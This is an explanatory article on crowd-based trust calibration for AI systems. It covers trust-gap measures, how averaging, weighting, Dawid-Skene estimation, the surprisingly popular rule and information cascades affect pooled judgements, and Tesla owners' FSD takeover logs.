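# Crowd-based trust calibration: combining many users' judgements of AI systems

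## What it means for a crowd's trust in an AI system to be calibrated

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable that system is. Researchers first studied it in autopilots, plant controllers and other automation, and now use the same terms for AI systems such as chatbots and decision aids. Crowd-based trust calibration is a newer, less precisely defined idea with no settled method. The idea is that combining many users' votes, ratings, reports, downloads and payments might produce a more accurate judgement of an AI system than most users would reach alone.

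People sometimes trust automation too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both. Pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

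### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine. A narrower definition is easier to work with when pooling many people's judgements. In this definition, trust is a user's expectation that a system will do a given task well, and trustworthiness is how reliably the system does that task. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) stress in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas perceived trustworthiness is the user's assessment of it and can be mistaken. Users over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness and under-trust it when their trust falls short.

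Reliance is acting on a system's output. It often follows trust, but people can have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, as Lee and See point out, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, note that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped them judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

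A user can rely on a system at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Suppose a system gives correct advice 80 per cent of the time and a user accepts its advice 80 per cent of the time, choosing at random. The rates match, but the user accepts 80 per cent of the incorrect advice and rejects 20 per cent of the correct advice. This is why Raees and Papangelis favour measures of whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

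A trust signal is anything users do that an observer reads as evidence of trust, such as a rating, vote, report, download or payment. The person or program that submits it is called a rater. Ratings are closer to stated trust, while downloads and payments are closer to reliance, so a scheme that combines them is measuring two different things. For example, if an employer requires a thousand employees to install a tool, the resulting downloads may not reflect any trust in it.

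Trust is an attitude and not obviously a probability, so putting it on the same 0-to-1 scale as reliability needs some justification. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) offers some support. Each participant rated their trust in fifteen predictions of an AI system and estimated how accurate each prediction was. The two answers correlated at 0.87, and trust averaged 0.70 and estimated accuracy 0.72. However, participants gave both answers about the same predictions in the same sitting, which may have made the answers more similar. There is also evidence that a single score loses information. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on the most common trust questionnaire, and two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a single scale. A middling score could therefore come from someone with no strong view or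 from someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the system.

### The size of the gap

Recent work turns calibration into a subtraction. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, a prototype that monitors trust while people use a chatbot, write it as

gap = H − M

where H is an estimate of the user's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, each between 0 and 1. A tolerance τ makes a band around zero. If the gap lies between −τ and +τ, the user counts as well calibrated; above +τ the user over-trusts, and below −τ the user under-trusts. With τ at 0.10, a user at 0.90 and a system at 0.75 give a gap of 0.15, which is over-trust. Ding and colleagues treat τ as a design choice and recommend a smaller one where mistakes are more dangerous.

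Both terms are estimates, and in the prototype both were rough. H combined users' reliance, measured by whether they accepted the chatbot's output, with their stated trust, measured by their own ratings. The effective weights were 0.845 for reliance and 0.155 for stated trust. M started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the specific hiring, financial or legal task, then changed with an observer's judgements of events in the conversation. The developers list that starting point as a departure from what the design required. A gap of zero between the two estimates is weak evidence of calibration, because both may be off by the same amount.

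Many experiments do not measure the difference between trust and reliability. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies and found that the most common method is to compare groups and call trust calibrated if people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This method shows whether trust rises with reliability, but not whether the level of trust is right. Users who trust a 90 per cent reliable system at 0.99 and a 60 per cent reliable one at 0.85 would count as calibrated, even though they over-trust both. Any crowd ranking of AI systems has the same limit, since the best of several poor systems still ranks first.

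### From one user to many

Nearly all research on trust calibration is about one user and one system. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (2022), a survey of the field, explicitly covers only a single human and a single agent, and Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, observes that researchers usually study reliance one user at a time. An exception is *TIP* (2023), which models teams of several people and several robots, in which one person's experience with a robot can change a colleague's trust in it. But how trust spreads through a team is a different problem from how to combine many people's trust into one judgement. A small calculation is the best place to start on the problem of combining trust.

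Suppose an AI system answers 80 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly, so its reliability is 0.80. Half of its users trust it completely, at 1.0, and the other half trust it at 0.6. Their average trust is 0.80, which matches the system's reliability, but every user is wrong by 0.20. Those who trust it completely have no reason to check an answer, and the others will discard or recheck many correct answers.

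An identity explains how this can be. Call the reliability r, the trust of each user x, and the average trust m. A user's error, x − r, is the sum of two parts: the user's distance from the average, x − m, and the average's distance from the truth, m − r. Square this sum and take the mean over all users. The cross term drops out, because distances from an average add up to zero, and what remains can be rearranged as

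(m − r)² = mean of (x − r)² − mean of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their judgements. In the example that is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. Other crowds judging the same system come out differently:

| Users' trust (true reliability 0.80) | Average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
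|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1.0, half at 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Half at 1.0, half at 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three quarters at 1.0, one quarter at 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All at 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

A variance cannot be negative, so the squared error of the crowd's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But when everyone makes the same mistake, averaging removes none of it, however many people take part. The row with three quarters at 1.0 also describes the original, evenly split crowd if enthusiasts leave ratings three times as often as doubters. The published average then rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although nobody's opinion has changed.

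Users of AI systems can make the same mistake for several reasons, such as all seeing the same output. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people who judge online information in sequence and all see the same AI credibility signal. It distinguishes the accuracy they believe the signal has from its true accuracy. If they share a wrong belief about the signal, their judgements will be biased in the same direction.

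Users may also learn from one another. Biswas simulated 400 users who, at each of 100 steps, solved a task alone, accepted an AI answer unchecked, or checked it. Learning from neighbours' experiences sharply narrowed the spread of trust but left the average unchanged. For a simpler version, in which users repeatedly move their trust towards a weighted average of their neighbours', Biswas proves that the crowd's average stays the same if everyone has equal total influence. By the identity, social learning can then bring individuals only as close to the truth as the crowd's average already was. The evenly split crowd would settle at 0.80, and every user would be calibrated. A crowd with an average of 0.90 would settle there, with each user over-trusting by 0.10 and their agreement seeming to confirm that level of trust.

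The average stayed steady only under certain conditions. When the simulated users could also see how many neighbours accepted answers unchecked, and this made doing the same more attractive, the measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Biswas presents the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, and its figures don't predict how real users will behave. The simulation assumes that users learn the truth about an answer only by checking it, while unchecked use leaves a noisier and more favourable impression. If real users are at all like this, a large number of ratings from people who never check is weaker evidence than its size suggests, whatever the rating scheme.

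### One score for several tasks

Calibration compares trust with reliability on a given task, and most AI systems do many tasks. Suppose a system has a reliability of 0.95 on routine tasks and 0.50 on rare ones, and nine tasks in ten are routine. Its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905. If a crowd estimates this figure perfectly and every user adopts it, people with routine tasks under-trust the system by 0.045, which hardly matters. But people with rare tasks over-trust it by 0.405, because it fails on half of those tasks.

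Lee and See describe trust as having high functional specificity when it follows the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and low functional specificity when it reflects the system as a whole. They also define temporal specificity, the degree to which trust keeps up with changes in capability over time, and resolution, the degree to which differences in capability are matched by differences in trust. A single crowd score has low functional specificity because it covers the whole system. It will also have low temporal specificity if it keeps averaging in ratings from before the developer changed the system. Splitting the score by task and version fixes both problems but leaves fewer raters for each part, and the fewest for rare tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

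### Estimates, users and decisions

People who propose pooling users' judgements may want a correct estimate of a system's reliability, individual users whose trust is calibrated, or a correct decision to deploy or block the system. These aims are easy to confuse, and a scheme can achieve one while failing at the others.

In the example of the evenly split crowd, the crowd's estimate was correct even though its users were not calibrated. Publishing that estimate could help calibrate them only if they noticed it, believed it and used it in place of their own for the right task. People also don't always read such scores as estimates. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) draws on research into how people judge websites, where endorsement by other users triggers a "bandwagon" shortcut in which people assume that something is good because others approve of it.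 The shortcut works just as well when the approval has nothing to do with reliability.

Whether to deploy a system depends on the harm its errors do as well as on its reliability. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong answer loses c, using the system is worthwhile when its reliability exceeds c/(1 + c). When c is 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a crowd that rates a system of reliability 0.80 at 0.90 still makes the right decision, because both figures are above the threshold. When c is 6, the threshold rises to about 0.86, and the same overestimate leads someone to deploy a system they should have blocked. Even a perfect estimate of overall reliability can mislead. The system with an overall reliability of 0.905 exceeds both thresholds, but if its rare tasks are the dangerous ones, a hospital or a bank would still do well not to use it for them.

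### Tasks without a right answer

This account of calibration assumes that reliability has a true value. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many uses of AI it has none. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct by the tool's standard, so trust in it was warranted, but that is very weak evidence of whether the hiker decided well.

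They argue that calibration needs a way to judge whether an output is correct, a stable reference point, and a fixed set of options and goals. Advice on a career or a medical treatment may lack all three, and the AI system may change what the user wants, which shifts the standard for judging it. Crowds add another difficulty, because two users who rate the same advice differently may agree entirely on its consequences but want different things. In that case, their average rating doesn't estimate any single quantity.

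Benk and Sokol argue that a mathematical framework for calibration, with explicit utilities and an optimal benchmark, works only once someone has settled what the problem is, so better mathematics alone is not enough. A more modest approach is to confine calibration to tasks with checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a cited court case exists or whether a forecast came true. Benk and Sokol grant that trust calibration is useful for well-defined, clearly scoped problems, and experiments on pooling judgements can use questions with known answers for the same reason. This approach seems sound, but it excludes much of what people ask chatbots for. It also requires limits on how the scores are used, because a score that a crowd earned for a system on checkable questions can easily end up as a general recommendation, which users would then apply to questions where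 no one has measured anything.

### Four questions for any pooling scheme

Schemes that pool trust signals differ widely, from public votes on chatbots to ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents. They can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

Users' judgements can take the form of a star rating, a choice between two answers or a payment. These carry different information, and each may concern one task or the whole system. It also matters whether the rater could tell if the output was correct.

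A scheme's aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many trust signals into one score, ranking or decision. The identity above holds if the rule is a plain average, or a weighted average with the same weights throughout. A median or a ranking has to be analysed separately.

Raters may have little reason to report honestly. Checking an AI system's answer takes effort, and a careful rating mostly benefits other people. Some raters also have a stake in the result, such as a developer whose product is being rated or a competitor's employee.

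In a Sybil attack, one party distorts the crowd's result by creating many identities and posing as many raters. If 100 real users give an average rating of 0.80, adding 100 invented users who each give 1.0 raises the average to 0.90. Where accounts are free, this costs the attacker almost nothing.

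## Pooling judgements when the truth is known

Researchers can test an aggregation rule by applying it to questions whose answers they know and counting how often it picks the right one. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues did this in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (2025), with 376 people and 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to mark how probable they thought it was by clicking on a bar from 0 to 1. Everyone rated every claim over six sessions, producing 451,200 ratings. The same format would suit questions about AI systems, such as how likely a chatbot's answer is to be correct.

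### From majority vote to weighted odds

Stinson and colleagues counted a rating as right if it fell on the correct side of 0.5. A random participant was right about 62 per cent of the time, and a majority vote was right about 70 per cent of the time once each claim had ten or more ratings. A majority vote counts ratings of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same "yes", so it discards how certain people were. Averaging the probabilities keeps that information, and it was right about 75 per cent of the time with 100 ratings per claim.

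Working with odds did slightly better. A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds is the logit. Suppose four people rate a claim at 0.95, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Their average is just under 0.49, so the claim counts as false. Their odds are 19, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to about 2.1 to 1 in favour, so the claim counts as true. The confident rater has more influence with odds because moving from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly doubles them.

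Multiplying the raters' odds, which is the same as adding their logits, is the correct rule if all raters are well calibrated and each has separate evidence. Averaging the logits gives a less extreme probability on the same side of 0.5. Averaging was right about 77 per cent of the time with 50 or more ratings per claim.

The largest gain came from treating raters as individuals. The researchers used 600 claims with known answers to estimate two numbers for each person: c, the factor by which the person exaggerates the evidence, and b, a general lean towards one answer. They then replaced each rating r with a corrected one:

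corrected logit = logit(r)/c − b

For someone with c = 2 and no lean, a rating of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to the truth gets a corrected logit of zero and has no influence. Correcting each person's ratings separately raised accuracy to about 82 per cent. Applying one average correction to everybody brought no improvement, so the gain came from correcting for differences between people.

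| Rule | Known answers used | Approximate accuracy with many ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater | None | 62% |
| Majority vote | None | 70% |
| Average probability | None | 75% |
| Average logit | None | 77% |
| Average logit after correcting each rater | 600 | 82% |
| Weighting by accuracy inferred from the ratings alone | None | 83% |

The last two rules did not differ significantly, which makes the bottom row the striking one, since it used no answer key.

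A trust score also needs to be calibrated, because a score of 0.95 can be on the right side of 0.5 and still be far too confident. Adding logits gave very overconfident probabilities because it treated people who had read or heard the same things as independent sources. The rule in the bottom row was overconfident for the same reason, while the plain average was underconfident. Stinson and colleagues fixed this by fitting a final correction to about 100 claims with known answers, and the correction also worked on 950 other claims. So a crowd can often find the right answer without an answer key, but someone still has to check a modest number of cases to calibrate its probabilities.

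The researchers assigned participants to seven feedback conditions, some with imaginary coins that rewarded overconfidence or excessive caution, and found no significant difference in how well the pooled judgements worked. This was a mild test of incentives, since nobody had a product to promote. The weighted rule can cope with a rater who is reliably wrong, because it learns to count that person's "yes" as evidence for "no". It is harder to stop someone who earns a high weight by rating hundreds of claims honestly and then uses it on the few claims they want to distort. Stinson and colleagues say that their methods do not address this.

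### Inferring accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody has the true answer. They applied the method to patient records, where several people may record the same fact differently. The estimates come from how often observers agree with one another.

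Suppose A, B and C each mark thousands of chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. A is right 90 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C 60 per cent, but an observer does not know these rates. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the three make their mistakes independently, this happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. In the same way, A and C agree 58 per cent of the time and B and C 56 per cent, and the observer can see all three agreement rates.

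Write e = 2p − 1 for the advantage over guessing of a rater whose accuracy is p, and g for the rate at which two raters agree. If raters are equally accurate on correct and incorrect items, 2g − 1 equals the product of the two raters' advantages. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and

e(A)² = (0.48 × 0.16)/0.12 = 0.64

So e(A) is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. The observer has recovered it without checking a single answer.

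With many raters, missing ratings and different error rates for correct and incorrect items, there is no such neat formula. Dawid and Skene used an iterative procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Give each item a provisional answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's marks with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
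4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the example, the procedure ends up giving A's marks odds of 9 to 1 of being right, B's 4 to 1 and C's 1.5 to 1. If A marks an answer correct and the other two mark it incorrect, the odds that it is correct are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, assuming that half of all answers are correct. That is a probability of 0.60, so A's mark outweighs the other two. A simple majority vote would be right 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for A alone.

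Stinson and colleagues adapted this method to probabilities. For each person, they estimated how often ratings fell into each of five ranges when a claim was true and when it was false. The adapted method did significantly better than the original did on yes-or-no versions of the same ratings. Another extension, GLAD, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, GLAD sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. This helps avoid marking raters down for attempting difficult items.

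All of these methods need several ratings from each person, and many users of an app leave only one. Stinson and colleagues trained a regression for this situation, using the average rating and the shape of the distribution of ratings for claims with known answers, and ignoring who gave each rating. With at least 100 such claims for training and 188 ratings per new claim, it also reached about 83 per cent. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it was no longer significantly more accurate than simpler rules.

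### When raters share an error

Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong. A, B and C would agree with one another just as often if they were right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time as if they were right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The method therefore also has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

It also needs their mistakes to be independent, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose that B and C start copying their marks from the same AI checker, which is right 60 per cent of the time. They now always agree with each other, and each agrees with A 58 per cent of the time. From these figures, the formula above gives B and C an accuracy of 100 per cent and A an accuracy of 58 per cent. It therefore ranks the best rater last,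 and collecting more marks from the same three people will not correct the error.

Weaker dependence also limits what a crowd can add. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of raters who are right, when each of N raters is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

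If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If ρ is 0.2, a crowd of 1,000 has about the same variance as five independent raters, and no crowd, however large, has a lower variance than those five.

Language models are an extreme case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 of them on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent chose the same wrong option. A weighted vote might get closer to the best model, but the Dawid–Skene method would be a risky way to find the weights, because it infers accuracy from agreement, and models can agree on wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the proportion of questions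 on which every model gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

People also have shared blind spots. If each person is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35 per cent of the time, and larger crowds do worse still. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among human labellers. In the experimental blocks where their target was rarest or most common, the crowd's error rate rose as more people judged each case. Serious mistakes by a generally good AI system are also rare, so a majority of users may be worst at noticing them.

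### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority knows something that the majority does not. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is large and historically important. People who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and expect most others to get it wrong. The researchers therefore ask everyone to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it comes second.

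They compare this with a question whose majority answer is right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their idealised version, everyone reasons correctly from the evidence they have, and the votes and levels of confidence are identical for the two questions:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
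| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong. People's predictions of the vote distinguish the two questions. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95 per cent of people in this example would vote yes. Because it isn't, 67 per cent do. People don't know which of the two situations they are in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 67 and 95 per cent. More people therefore vote no than anyone predicted.

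Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose and artworks to price. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The art study shows why a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. In effect, the surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 per cent.

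The rule did less well on general knowledge, where it cut errors by 14 per cent. People predicted a fairly even split on most of those questions, which left little room for surprise. The rule also has theoretical weaknesses. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs a case with three possible answers in which the most surprisingly popular one is wrong. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote when the respondents are language models. This result matters for any scheme in which some raters are programs. The rule also cannot find an answer that nobody gives. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 responses to each question from language models, and when the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the responses only 43 per cent of the time.

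The rule suits AI systems whose mistakes look convincing. Suppose a chatbot cites a court case that does not exist. Most users assume the case is real and expect others to agree. A few look it up, find nothing and expect to be outvoted, which is the pattern the rule relies on. However, Prelec and colleagues did not test the rule on errors of this kind. A dishonest rater could also help an answer win by predicting very few votes for it. To discourage this, the researchers suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule designed to make honest answers the most profitable.

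### Judging in turn

In the experiments with human raters described so far, people gave their answers without first seeing anyone else's. On most platforms people see others' answers before giving their own, and economists have studied the consequences since 1992 under the name "information cascade".

Suppose a new AI tool is either reliable or unreliable, and both are equally likely. People try it in turn. Each person gets a private impression that is right 70 per cent of the time, then publicly recommends the tool or warns against it. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them, and goes with their own impression if the evidence is evenly balanced.

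The first person follows their own impression. The second does too, because a conflicting impression only balances the first person's choice. If the first two choices agree, they outweigh any conflicting impression the third person has, so the third person copies them. The third person's choice then reveals nothing about their own impression, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. If the first two choices disagree, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

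For each pair, the chance that both impressions are right is 0.7² = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3² = 0.09. The remaining 0.42 is a disagreement, which only delays the result. The probability that the crowd locks onto the wrong answer is therefore

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5 per cent

On average, only about 3.4 people act on their own impressions before the cascade starts, and the number who follow makes no difference. If 101 people with the same impressions voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Each person in the cascade makes the best choice available to them, but that choice hides their evidence from everyone else.

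Small changes to the rules affect how much the crowd learns. If people copied the previous person when the evidence was balanced, everyone would follow the first person and the crowd would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If people gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes, the crowd would go on learning. After two recommendations, a third person with a bad impression should put the probability that the tool is reliable at 0.70, and one with a good impression should put it at 0.93. Both would recommend the tool, so only their probabilities would show later users that their impressions differed.

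### When everyone sees the same AI signal

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* extends this model to people who judge news stories and all see the same AI verdict. If the AI is more accurate than a single person's private impression, the first person follows it regardless of their own view, and so does everyone else. The crowd is then right exactly as often as the AI, and its members' own impressions never become public.

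A crowd can often correct a weaker AI. When people's impressions are right 70 per cent of the time, the crowd keeps a correct AI verdict about 89 per cent of the time and overturns an incorrect one about 62 per cent of the time. But even a weak verdict can make the crowd settle sooner, because one person who agrees with it is enough to start a cascade. With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd is right in about 78 per cent of cases, compared with 84.5 per cent for the crowd without an AI in the earlier example. That comparison depends on how people handle balanced evidence, since a crowd that copied its first member would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

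People decide whether to copy the AI based on how accurate they think it is, but its actual accuracy determines how often the copied answers are right. In simulations with an AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time, the crowd was right about 77 per cent of the time if users treated the AI as weak, but only about 55 per cent if they believed it was better than their own impressions. Under-trust reduces the crowd's accuracy less. By the same formulas, a crowd that treats a 95 per cent accurate AI as weak will be right about 87 per cent of the time, a loss of 8 percentage points compared with 22 for the over-trusting crowd.

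The researchers fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. A third of the sequences had no AI, a third showed people its verdict before they formed an impression, and a third showed it afterwards. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, while people's own impressions were right about 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Anyone who knew these figures should always have followed the AI. On average, people who saw its verdict afterwards gave it about half the weight of their own impression, which was still as much as they gave three or four earlier judgements by other people. Those who saw it first gave it as much weight as about six earlier judgements.

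Participants varied widely around this average. About 46 per cent trusted their own impression much more than the AI, and about 20 per cent gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The model could not clearly classify the rest. These estimates come from one experiment in which the same people took part in many sequences, so they are better evidence that such differences exist than of how common they are.

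For misinformation, the danger is that an AI's mistake becomes a public consensus. When the AI in the experiment was wrong, the groups that saw its verdict reached the correct answer well under half the time. Such a consensus can look like overwhelming evidence to an outsider. If ten people judged independently, were each right 70 per cent of the time and all agreed, the odds that they were right would be almost 4,800 to 1. If all ten had copied an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, the odds would be under 6 to 1. The model covers what people judge to be true, which only roughly predicts what they share.

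Whether a crowd should follow an AI also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If private impressions are right 70 per cent of the time and both errors are equally bad, following the AI is better than treating it as weak once its accuracy exceeds about 84.5 per cent. If endorsing a falsehood is three times as bad as missing a truth, the threshold rises to about 94 per cent.

In the simulations, showing different users independent AI verdicts raised the accuracy of a mixed crowd of under-trusting and over-trusting users from 0.85 to 0.99 with a strong AI and from 0.77 to 0.88 with a weak one. But the simulated verdicts had independent errors. If real models resemble the 15 that took the Colombian law test and mostly shared the same wrong answers, using several of them will help much less. Another simulated remedy, calling in an expert when a consensus was slow to form, rarely helped crowds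 that trusted the AI too much, because they reached a consensus immediately.

### Showing users the crowd's score

A crowd's current trust score is another signal that every user sees, but unlike the AI verdict in the model, it changes as users respond to it. Suppose an AI system's reliability is 0.80 and its first ten ratings happen to average 0.90. Later users have private estimates that average 0.80, but each submits a rating halfway between their own estimate and the displayed score. After 100 ratings the score will still be about 0.83, compared with 0.81 if nobody had seen it. After 1,000 ratings the remaining error will be about ten times as large as with independent ratings. The score eventually recovers because graded ratings continue to carry some private information, but it might not recover if users could only give a thumbs up or down.

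In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how other people's opinions change reliance on AI. In their first experiment, 428 people decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw another person's answer for each review. Depending on the group, these answers agreed with the AI about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the time.

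Seeing a second opinion made people more likely to reject the AI's advice, both when it was incorrect and when it was correct, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer and felt more confident when they were right. A second experiment with 516 people had similar results, whether participants believed that the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. The quality of the opinions partly explains these results. Peers who agreed with the AI on only 30 per cent of the reviews could have been right about no more than 55 per cent of them, yet their opinions lowered reliance on the AI more than those of peers who usually agreed with it.

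In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for second opinions. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI's wrong advice than comparable people who saw no second opinions, and they did not reject its correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The evidence here is weaker than in their comparisons of randomly assigned groups, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't.

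These results are a reason to ask users for their own rating before showing them the crowd's, and to keep those first ratings separate from any later revisions. The experiment with news stories also supports this, since the AI's verdict had more influence on people who saw it first. It is harder to say whether a displayed score would help users rely on the right answers. The peers in these experiments gave opinions on the same review the participant saw, whereas a trust score of 0.80 is the same for every answer, so users cannot tell from it which one in five to reject.

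## Tesla owners' reports of when they took over from the driving software

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when it makes a mistake. The number of miles between takeovers is an obvious measure of reliability. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, Tesla had never published this figure as of 2025. Some owners keep their own count on the FSD Community Tracker, a public website run by Elias Martinez, one of the software's first testers. Unlike the results of the experiments on pooling judgements, the tracker's results can't be checked against known answers, because nobody outside Tesla knows how reliable each version is.

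### What drivers log

According to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, drivers record problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip, and the entries later go to an online tracker. A takeover, known in the tracker as a disengagement, means the driver had to steer, brake or press the accelerator firmly. It is critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or because the car missed a red light or drove on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane or merged badly. A light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a takeover.

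The headline figure is a simple ratio:

miles per critical takeover = total miles driven on FSD / number of critical takeovers

In mid-2025, the average for version 13.2.9 was 342 miles per critical takeover. Drivers had logged 40,000 miles on that version, so the average was based on about 117 critical takeovers. Every mile counts equally, so someone who logs 5,000 miles has ten times the influence of someone who logs 500.

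Pooling owners' reports is useful because serious mistakes have become too rare for one driver to judge their frequency. In June 2026, version 14 averaged about 1,950 miles between critical takeovers. At that rate, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would make one about every two months, and would need years to tell whether an update had helped.

### Evidence about the car and the driver

Drivers take over when the car does something alarming and they decide not to wait and see what happens, so the number of takeovers depends on both how the software drives and how much drivers trust it. Suppose a version of the software causes ten alarming situations every 10,000 miles. A nervous driver who takes over in all ten averages 1,000 miles per takeover. If the same driver grows more confident over a few months and takes over in only five, the average doubles to 2,000 miles, although the software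 hasn't changed.

The driver may have been too nervous before or may be too relaxed now. The figure doesn't show which, because once a driver takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. A higher figure also gives drivers a reason to trust the software, and if they then take over less often, the figure rises again. A writer at Electrek who had urged caution for over a decade admitted to becoming more complacent after often travelling hundreds of miles without intervening. This is one person's account, but that kind of complacency would make the software look better than it is.

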